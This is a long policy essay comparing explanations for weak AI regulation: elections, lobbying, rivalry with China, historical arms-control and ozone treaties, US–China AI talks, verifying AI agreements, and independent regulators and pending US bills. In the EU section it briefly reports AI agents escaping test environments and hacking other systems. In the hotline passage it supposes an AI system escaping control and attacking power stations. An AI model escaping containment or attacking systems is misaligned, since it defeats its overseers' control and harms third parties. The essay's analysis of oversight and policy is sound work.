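Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part voters could see. This is what the theory of electoral impatience would predict. A local ban on data centres protects residents from noise and higher bills within a year or two, and they can see that it has worked, which is rarely true of a safety test. Politicians who learned from these results would promise to block data centres before promising to test AI models.

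A ban on data centres is also a poor substitute for a safety rule. A company that cannot build in one Ohio town can build in another state or abroad, and the systems it trains there will be no safer. If enough places refused, the shortage of computing power might slow AI development as a side effect, but nobody would have agreed on how to use the extra time.

### The European Union delays some rules and enforces others

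The European Union passed the world's most comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. Before it passed, France and Germany persuaded the other governments to weaken its requirements for the large models on which many AI products depend. They cited competitiveness, and each had a young AI company that it hoped would catch up with American companies.

In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU laws, proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest, or by August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission said standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply.

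This is a good reason for a delay, if it is the real one, because a rule that nobody knows how to follow may produce paperwork instead of safety. But Chatham House attributes Europe's wider shift from safety to competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. It reports that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose more than 50 percent in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

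Electoral impatience is a less likely explanation in Europe than in Washington, because European commissioners do not run for office, although the national governments that nominate them do face voters. Belief in an AI race is also a weak explanation, since Europe has few companies that could hope to build the most powerful systems first.

The EU also kept the part of the law that matters most for catastrophic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply mainly to a handful of developers, most of them American or Chinese, while the delay helps thousands of businesses that use AI in Europe.

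That pattern fits Jacobs's idea, developed from pension reforms, that governments more readily impose burdens on groups with less influence over them. Unlike OpenAI, European banks and manufacturers have close ties to European governments. But the pattern also fits reasonable caution, because the most powerful models pose the largest risks and a few companies are easier to supervise than thousands. Governments afraid of an American backlash would probably have made the opposite choice.

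The European Commission has yet to show how firmly it will use its powers under the AI Act. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers such tests. Limited funding also constrains enforcement. Chatham House notes that the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the act, while forecasters expected the largest computing companies to invest $527 billion worldwide in 2026.

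### Britain promises a bill and postpones it

Britain comes closest to a direct test of whether approaching elections deter governments from regulating AI. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons that July and did not have to hold another election until 2029. If governments avoid safeguards mainly because an election is near, this one should have passed these rules quickly.

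The UK's Labour government postponed its planned AI bill during its first year. Press reports in early 2025 said that ministers were reluctant to diverge from the new Trump administration, and ministers later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. According to Chatham House, the government focused on securing American investment and making its business environment more like that of the United States.

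Labour had the electoral safety that Jacobs thinks governments need for a policy investment, but it may have lacked confidence in the return. The bill would have covered mostly American companies, so Britain could have annoyed them and their government without making their systems much safer. Britain would also have borne any loss of data centres or research jobs, even though most of the benefit would have gone to people in other countries.

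This is a rivalry problem, but Britain's rivals here were friendly countries competing for the same investment, and China scarcely mattered. Britain and its rivals might each have preferred that all of them adopt similar rules, but each feared being the only one to do so.

Britain's Conservative government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and committed £100 million to it over two years. Labour kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities, which is the kind of cheap step an uncertain government should take. But it depends largely on companies' willingness to give it access, and the promised bill could have made that access compulsory. A government that wanted better evidence before regulating had a strong reason to pass at least that part.

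### Comparing the explanations

The electoral calendar predicts these decisions poorly. If elections make leaders impatient, the effect should be strongest just before a vote and weakest just after one. But American and British leaders both turned away from safeguards soon after winning an election, and the most forceful American intervention came less than five months before one. Three decisions are too few to reject the theory, and other things changed at the same time, but they count against blaming weak AI rules mainly on the next election.

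Elections may affect AI policy more through what voters can see than through when they vote. American politicians rushed to promise limits on data centres because such limits have immediate local benefits, while both parties said little about testing or catastrophic risk. This is still a form of short-termism if the public would give those risks more weight on reflection. It can affect a government at any point in its term, so a study that only checked whether safeguards weakened before elections would miss it.

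Lobbying explains more of the detail, including the campaign against state laws and perhaps the chip sales. Its influence is hard to measure because donors usually support politicians who already agree with them, but it is easier to judge when companies disagree, as they did in 2026. Leaders who sided with Leading the Future on some questions and Anthropic on others would probably be acting on their own views, while it would be harder to defend those who always sided with the larger donor.

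The belief that the United States is in a race with China fits American statements well, but it cannot explain why Europe and Britain also hesitated. They feared that investment would go elsewhere, and they would still have that worry if China stopped developing AI. An agreement between the United States and China would remove the main argument American politicians give for refusing safeguards, but smaller countries would also need some assurance that their neighbours would not undercut them.

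A government can reasonably use uncertainty as an excuse only if it tries to reduce that uncertainty. By that standard, Britain's testing institute counts in its government's favour, while the loss of America's reporting rule in 2025 and the secrecy around its 2026 framework count against the Trump administration. If the European Commission applies the rules for high-risk uses once the missing technical standards are ready, the delay was probably honest. A further delay would suggest that companies or governments wanted to avoid the cost.

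The new American Congress will provide another test from January 2027. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most powerful AI systems, but none had become law. Democrats will control both chambers after campaigning against large technology companies, and the next election will be almost two years away. If they limit data centres, fear of China will be a poor explanation for leaving the models unregulated, because limiting data centres would also slow American AI.

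## Restraint between rival states, from nuclear weapons to AI

American politicians who refuse to slow AI usually give China as the reason. Yet during the Cold War the United States agreed with the Soviet Union to limit nuclear and biological weapons, and it later joined almost every other country in phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Whether such limits held depended heavily on how much a country could gain by cheating and how soon others would notice.

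### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. President Truman's negotiator, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. The authority would inspect every country, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would dispose of its bombs once this system was working.

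The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries first banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks within three months, then settling the details of inspection. A UN commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

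Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's sequence would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet sequence would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Even if both governments preferred a world without bombs to an arms race, which would have made the game a stag hunt, neither sequence gave both of them enough assurance. Stalin may not have had that preference. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might have continued it in secret whatever the agreement, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would.

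Elections probably made American concessions harder. Truman picked Baruch partly because senators trusted him, and in August 1946 Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with allies. A president who agreed to disarm first would have struggled to win the two-thirds Senate vote needed for a treaty. However, Stalin was no more flexible, even though he didn't have to answer to voters.

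### Nuclear agreements that lasted, and some that did not

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals, so neither had to give up a monopoly. They began with the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions without inspections. Negotiators left out underground tests because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The two countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and all the later tests were underground.

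The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles, and each side used satellites to check the other's compliance. President Nixon signed it less than six months before an election he won in 49 states. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. One radar did not decide the Cold War, so the United States had time to pursue its complaint for six years.

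Satellites alone could not verify the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, because one Soviet factory still made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. American inspectors therefore stayed at the factory's gates and scanned what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

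When the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed US senators in the 1980s, they tended to rank mutual disarmament as the best outcome for the United States, but thought Soviet leaders would most like to arm while the United States disarmed. The senators may have given the answer that sounded best to a researcher. If they were sincere, and Soviet leaders held the mirror image of their view, the two countries were in a stag hunt that each mistook for a prisoner's dilemma. The arms race is more often described as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side held back because the other could resume building.

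Elections pushed leaders both towards and away from restraint. Hundreds of thousands of Americans marched for a nuclear freeze in 1982, and Reagan softened his language towards Moscow in January 1984, as he prepared to seek re-election. But Jimmy Carter never got the second treaty on long-range weapons, which he signed in 1979, through the Senate, and he asked senators to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Reagan campaigned against that treaty in 1980, then largely kept to its limits until 1986.

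The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted through six presidents before George W. Bush left it in 2002. President Trump left the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. Neither president sought the Senate's permission, so an American treaty is much easier to leave than to join. But Russia, which has no competitive presidential elections, was no more reliable. In 2023 it suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

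### A ban without inspectors

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required him to. His advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. Giving up the weapons made sense for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, so it hardly faced a prisoner's dilemma.

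The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the weapons worldwide but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

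Soviet leaders may have wanted an advantage while their rival held back. But Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also cheating. If their superiors believed this too, the convention failed partly because the United States had no way to prove that it had stopped. Inspectors could have provided evidence of American restraint as well as Soviet cheating.

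Electoral politics explains little of this. Voters lost almost nothing from Nixon's decision, and the Senate approved the convention unanimously. Secrecy mattered more, since no Soviet journalist or opposition party could expose the programme.

Governments later spent years drafting an inspection system. The Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors have to look closely enough to learn things that honest owners want to hide.

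### How the ozone treaty changed the payoffs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run. It valued the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion with the treaty and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. Cutting CFCs was therefore the dominant strategy for the United States.

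Countries with lower benefits might still have preferred to leave the work to others. The treaty penalized this by restricting members' trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Suppose joining costs a country 10 a year, and losing access to all its trading partners would cost it 20. If the loss is proportional to members' share of its trade, the country does better by joining only once that share exceeds half. The treaty therefore has the structure of a stag hunt, in which a large enough group of early members can bring in the rest. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined within two years.

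Companies changed their position too. Du Pont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation, but American manufacturers came to prefer a worldwide limit to a national one that would favour foreign competitors. Du Pont was also well placed to sell substitutes. When the Senate voted in March 1988, an election year, no senator opposed the treaty.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They could trace much of the increase to eastern China without permission to inspect factories there, because wind carried the gas to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell.

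These four cases show that elected leaders can accept limits close to an election when doing so requires them to give up little or when voters fear the technology. They also suggest that a popular treaty can still fail if the other government can cheat without being detected. The cases are too few and too different to measure the effect of elections.

### American and Chinese talks on AI, 2023 to September 2026

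At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that warned advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not limit anyone's work on it. Later that month, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry.

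In November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible but easy to make, because neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither offered a way to check the other's command system. Biden also had only two months left in office.

Under Trump, the two countries agreed to resume the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Such insight can give even a government that intends to race a reason to talk.

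On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the talks produced a proposal for each side to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That gave AI a regular place on the agenda, but because the same consultations cover tariffs, either side could bargain it away or suspend discussion of it during a dispute.

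Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. The White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

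Neither China nor the United States agreed to slow down AI development. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

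The channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked Chinese power stations, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 for similar reasons. The hotline did not stop the arms race, and the Soviet arsenal grew roughly tenfold over the next two decades. A hotline also works only if both sides are willing to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

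### What the November meeting produced

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out plans for an AI dialogue between the two countries. They would share methods of testing advanced models and open a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans included no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

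The main result Bessent announced afterwards was a promise about military AI. He said both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the strength of the promise depends largely on what counts as "major" and as "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 500 targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the promise would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

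Trump also said the leaders thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails for AI. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish account of a Reuters report. The same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

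In the November exchange, the two governments therefore widened a promise that required them to give up little. They did not limit what either country could build, and they kept competing elsewhere. Bessent said the military promise had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

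Trump resisted limits on development at both the September summit, less than six weeks before the midterms, and the November summit, just over two weeks after them. If fear of voters had been his main reason in September, he should have had more freedom to accept limits in November. Two meetings prove little, but they fit the pattern of other AI decisions since 2023.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written definition of an incident would make the channel more useful. Real restraint would require at least one of the two countries to give up something it would otherwise have built, and the other to be able to verify that it had done so.

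### Why AI is harder to check

An AI agreement would have to deal with features that made the earlier technologies difficult to control, and with some that they lacked.

| Technology | What inspectors can look for | Who makes it | Time before secret cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Silos, submarines and large factories | Governments and their contractors | Years |
| Biological weapons | Laboratories that may also make vaccines | Government laboratories | Months or years |
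| CFCs | Traces in the air | Chemical companies | Soon, but the gain is small |
| Advanced AI | Data centres, chips and records of their use | Mostly private companies | Perhaps months |

The largest AI systems need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can find them. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so governments could count them too. But a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks the same from above as one that answers customers' questions, and in this respect AI is closer to biology than to missiles.

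In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested a way for inspectors to check how an AI model was trained. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and inspectors would compare these with the developer's record of how it had trained the model. That could expose a banned training run on registered chips, but not one on chips that the inspectors did not know about. It would also do less to limit progress from better software than progress from more computing power.

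How reliable such inspection must be depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, successful cheating raises a state's payoff from 3 to 5, while getting caught in time lowers it to 1. A 50 percent chance of detection is therefore enough to remove the expected gain from cheating. But if secret success brought a permanent lead worth 21, a cheating state could gain 18 and lose only 2, so inspectors would need a 90 percent chance of catching it.

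Faster development makes that standard harder to meet. Suppose inspectors visit four times a year and have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden project on each visit. They would have a 99 percent chance of finding a missile programme that takes three years, but only a 76 percent chance of finding an AI project that takes one. A 76 percent chance would be enough to protect an agreement in the first version of the game but not in the second. To reach 90 percent within a year, inspectors would need seven visits. The extra visits would help only if each one gave inspectors a fresh chance of finding the project.

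Inspections could also leak the technology they are meant to control. An inspector who copied an AI model could run it the same day, without the factory needed to build a missile from copied blueprints. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of stealing AI technology, as Lim and Kok note, so they would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near a leading model. Inspectors might instead use sealed equipment that reports only whether a training run broke the rules, but both governments would have to trust the equipment.

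### Companies, substitutes and chips

Private developers complicate an agreement, but the ozone treaty shows that they can also help one. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also slowed his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI, like the American makers of CFCs, have a commercial reason to want foreign competitors to follow the same rules.

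Refrigerators kept working after manufacturers replaced CFCs with other chemicals, so customers hardly noticed the change. AI developers have no such substitute. If they found a way to build AI that was equally capable and much safer, restraint would become similarly easy, and governments might only need to spread the method. Sharing methods of testing models, as Bessent proposed, is useful for this reason even without a limit on development. A pause on the most capable systems is harder because companies and governments would have to go without capabilities they want.

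Access to chips could help enforce an AI agreement, as trade restrictions helped enforce the ozone treaty. The United States could offer China better chips in return for inspections, and withdraw them if China cheated. It now uses its chip restrictions to stay ahead, so China would not get them eased by slowing down. The offer may become less valuable over time. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to develop its own, though he thought China was many years behind.

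Exchanging chips for inspections would raise Baruch's problem of who goes first. China would not want to open its data centres while the United States kept both its lead and its restrictions, and the United States would not want to sell the chips before it could see how China used them. They could divide the exchange into ten steps, each with a small delivery of chips after a successful inspection. If either side broke the deal, the other would have risked only about a tenth of what it had agreed to give. This would work better for chips than for secrets, because the United States could stop the next delivery, but China could not take back what an inspector had already learned.

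## Independent agencies and binding rules

An exchange of chips for inspections would take years, and a new president could cancel it on the first day in office. Governments face the same difficulty at home, and some have responded by giving up part of their own power. One method is insulation, which gives a decision to a body that elected politicians cannot easily direct or dismiss. Central banks are the best-studied example. Another method is to write a promise into law, so that a later government has to repeal it in public. Britain's climate law is a prominent example.

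### What central banks gained from independence

A government that controls interest rates can create a boom before an election, as in Nordhaus's model. Even without an election, it may later have reason to break a promise of low inflation, as Kydland and Prescott argued. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. His model contains no elections, but a central banker with a long and secure term also does not need a pre-election boom.

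Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point, and society wants output two points above normal. Society's loss is the square of the gap between output and that target, plus half the square of inflation. Shocks are equally likely to raise or lower output by three points, and the central banker can respond to them after the public has formed its expectations. The table compares three central bankers.

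| Weight on inflation | Average inflation | Output after a bad shock | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as society | 4% | 1 point below normal | 15 |
| 2 | 1% | 2 points below normal | 9 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0% | 3 points below normal | 13 |

The first banker produces 4 percent inflation and no extra output on average, because people expect the inflation. The third ends inflation but does nothing about recessions. Rogoff concluded that the best central banker is stricter on inflation than society is but still cares about other goals. An AI regulator that cared only about catastrophe could make the third banker's mistake by blocking systems whose benefits clearly justified a tiny risk.

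In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation. Spain and New Zealand, with the least independent, averaged about 8 percent. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to involve no trade-off.

But a correlation across 16 countries does not prove that independence caused the low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may both protect its central bank and punish governments that let prices rise. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that financial firms, which dislike inflation, caused both the independence and the low inflation. If he was right, a country without such a lobby would gain little by copying Germany's central bank law. Turkey's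 central bank was legally independent, but President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022.

A government can benefit quickly from making an agency independent. In May 1997, days after winning an election, Britain's Labour government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Investors soon expected lower long-run inflation, which made government borrowing cheaper. A government that set up a strong AI regulator could not count on a similar benefit before the next election.

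### Britain's Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act of 2008 left British ministers in charge but made it harder for them to put off action quietly. It committed Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80 percent below 1990 levels by 2050. Since no minister in 2008 would have to answer for 2050, the act also required five-year carbon budgets, each a legal limit on total emissions. Ministers normally set each budget about 12 years before it begins, after an independent Climate Change Committee recommends a level. The committee also reports on progress every year, and the government has to reply.

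Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, writing for the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, discuss independent advisory and oversight bodies as one way to make democracies more forward-looking. The British committee can embarrass ministers but not overrule them.

Politicians' short horizons make it somewhat easier to set limits 12 years ahead, because the ministers who approve a budget will rarely have to meet it. Theresa May raised the 2050 target to net zero in June 2019, weeks before she left office, and the House of Commons agreed without a vote. Later ministers had to find the policies to meet the target.

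Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and closed its last coal power station in 2024. The act was probably only partly responsible. A recession cut emissions during the first budget, and a carbon tax on power stations from 2013 did much to make coal unprofitable. The act's effect on procedure is easier to see. In 2022 and 2024, after campaigners sued, judges ruled the government's plans for meeting later budgets unlawful, and ministers had to write new plans.

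The act depended on agreement between the main parties more than its legal form suggested, because Parliament can repeal it by a simple majority. Only a handful of MPs voted against it in 2008, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if she won the next election. Reform UK, which led opinion polls for much of that year, also wanted to abandon net zero. Britain need not hold the election until 2029, but a company planning a factory for the 2030s already has to allow for repeal.

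### Building these protections into AI law

Congress could give an AI regulator a board with fixed, staggered terms. If five members served five years each and one term ended every year, a new president could not appoint a majority until the third year. But whoever was president at the start would choose all five, and the fixed terms would protect those members whether they were cautious or reckless.

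Fixed terms also depend on the courts. In 1935 the US Supreme Court let Congress protect members of an independent commission from dismissal, but in 2020 it ruled that the president could dismiss the single head of a consumer protection agency at will. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, although the law allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

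A regulator whose members are secure in their posts still needs money. An early draft of a current American bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Congress would still have had to approve the money each year.

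A levy on developers would avoid the annual vote. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "very large" developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A 1 percent levy on that spending would raise at least $33 million a year from each such company, so four of them could replace the $100 million. But the regulator's income would grow with the industry it is meant to restrain.

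Rules can also take effect when tests show that a model has reached a certain capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. People who disagree about the danger may accept such a rule more easily, since those who doubt that the capability is near don't expect the rule to affect them soon. The rule becomes harder to keep once a model reaches the capability and companies ask for an exception. Congress had a similar problem with a law it passed in 1985 to cut spending automatically whenever the deficit exceeded a set limit. Congress loosened the limits in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990, when the law would have forced very deep cuts.

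Requiring approval before release helps with this problem, much as a ban on building would have helped in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. No hospital or bank depends on a system before its release, so refusing approval is less disruptive than withdrawing the system later. The developer also has to justify the release, whereas an official with only the power to block it would have to justify doing so. However, this requirement does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, perhaps to speed up its own research.

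### The American bills and the European law

So far the American government has relied heavily on voluntary promises. Gan notes that six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

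Three bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The table compares the three bills with the European Union's AI Act.

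| | Who tests models | What brings the rules into force for a developer | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Licensed private verifiers | In the July version, training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with further duties for larger companies | Block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Private verifiers | Seeking to release an advanced model | Refuse approval |
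| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside companies | Using a model internally or releasing it | Set safety standards, block release, limit how fast capabilities grow |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Training a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or a Commission decision | Restrict access to the market, impose fines |

None of the American regulators would be as insulated as a central bank, because the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time. The July version of FRONTIER provided especially little insulation. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an online post, points out that the bill relied on a new under secretary but created the position in a single line of its definitions. That line lets the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary and sets no fixed term.

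European commissioners have more protection. They serve five-year terms, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. But the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so it has to consider whether a fine on an American AI company might lead to tariffs on European cars. A separate agency could decide on the fine without weighing that risk.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year to train an equally capable model, one that takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below FRONTIER's threshold. The July version lets the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. It also leaves large developers to choose the capability levels at which they consider a model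 dangerous. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold and can designate a model that falls below it.

Any of the American bills would be harder to repeal than Britain's climate law. Opponents would need a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The EU's law is even harder to repeal, because the Commission would have to propose the repeal, and the European Parliament and most national governments would have to agree.

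A president hostile to an AI law might therefore neglect it instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an earlier proposal for checks before release and notes that such checks are only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. An understaffed office could approve models without proper review or delay them all, and either would discredit the law.

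State enforcement offers some protection against neglect. The July version of FRONTIER would let state attorneys general who opted in seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). But it would override new state laws on auditing and incident reporting, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the earlier draft harmful on balance because of its sweeping override.

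The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, and California may soon have such a law. In November, a report for Governor Newsom proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations in January.

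### Stable rules in a fast-moving field

Companies are more likely to spend money on safety if they expect the rules to last, but rules that stay the same may soon become outdated. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes private verifiers, said that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

Legislators can reply by fixing the aim and letting the regulator revise the methods. The July version of FRONTIER requires an annual review of the rules and revokes a verifier's licence if new technology makes its tests obsolete. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

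A regulator that can update a rule can also weaken it. Congress could let the regulator tighten rules on its own but require a congressional vote to loosen them, which is the opposite of FRONTIER's approach to its computing threshold. If the danger then proved smaller than feared, the country might be stuck with needless restrictions. An expiry date after five years would force Congress to reconsider, though opponents could wait for that date.

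With AI, a rule may also take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. In Gan's scenario, racing companies take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, and three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. If those 18 months began on the day the bill passed, most of its protections would start only as the companies reached that level.

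Congress can write bills quickly. FRONTIER's sponsors took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Setting up an office that can test the most advanced models will probably take longer than passing the law, so a government could start hiring before it settles the final rules.

### Expertise and capture

Most of the people who understand advanced AI best work, or used to work, for the companies that build it. A regulator needs their help, and its staff may come to see problems as they do or hope for jobs at those companies later. Economists call this capture. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

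Private verifiers would face a related temptation to be lenient with the developers who pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch to a more generous one. The July version of FRONTIER bars a developer and its auditor from holding financial interests in each other, but the developer still pays for the audit. Verifiers could lose their licences if models they had passed proved too dangerous. That threat is weaker when dangerous models seldom cause visible harm, since a lenient verifier might collect fees for years before anything went wrong.

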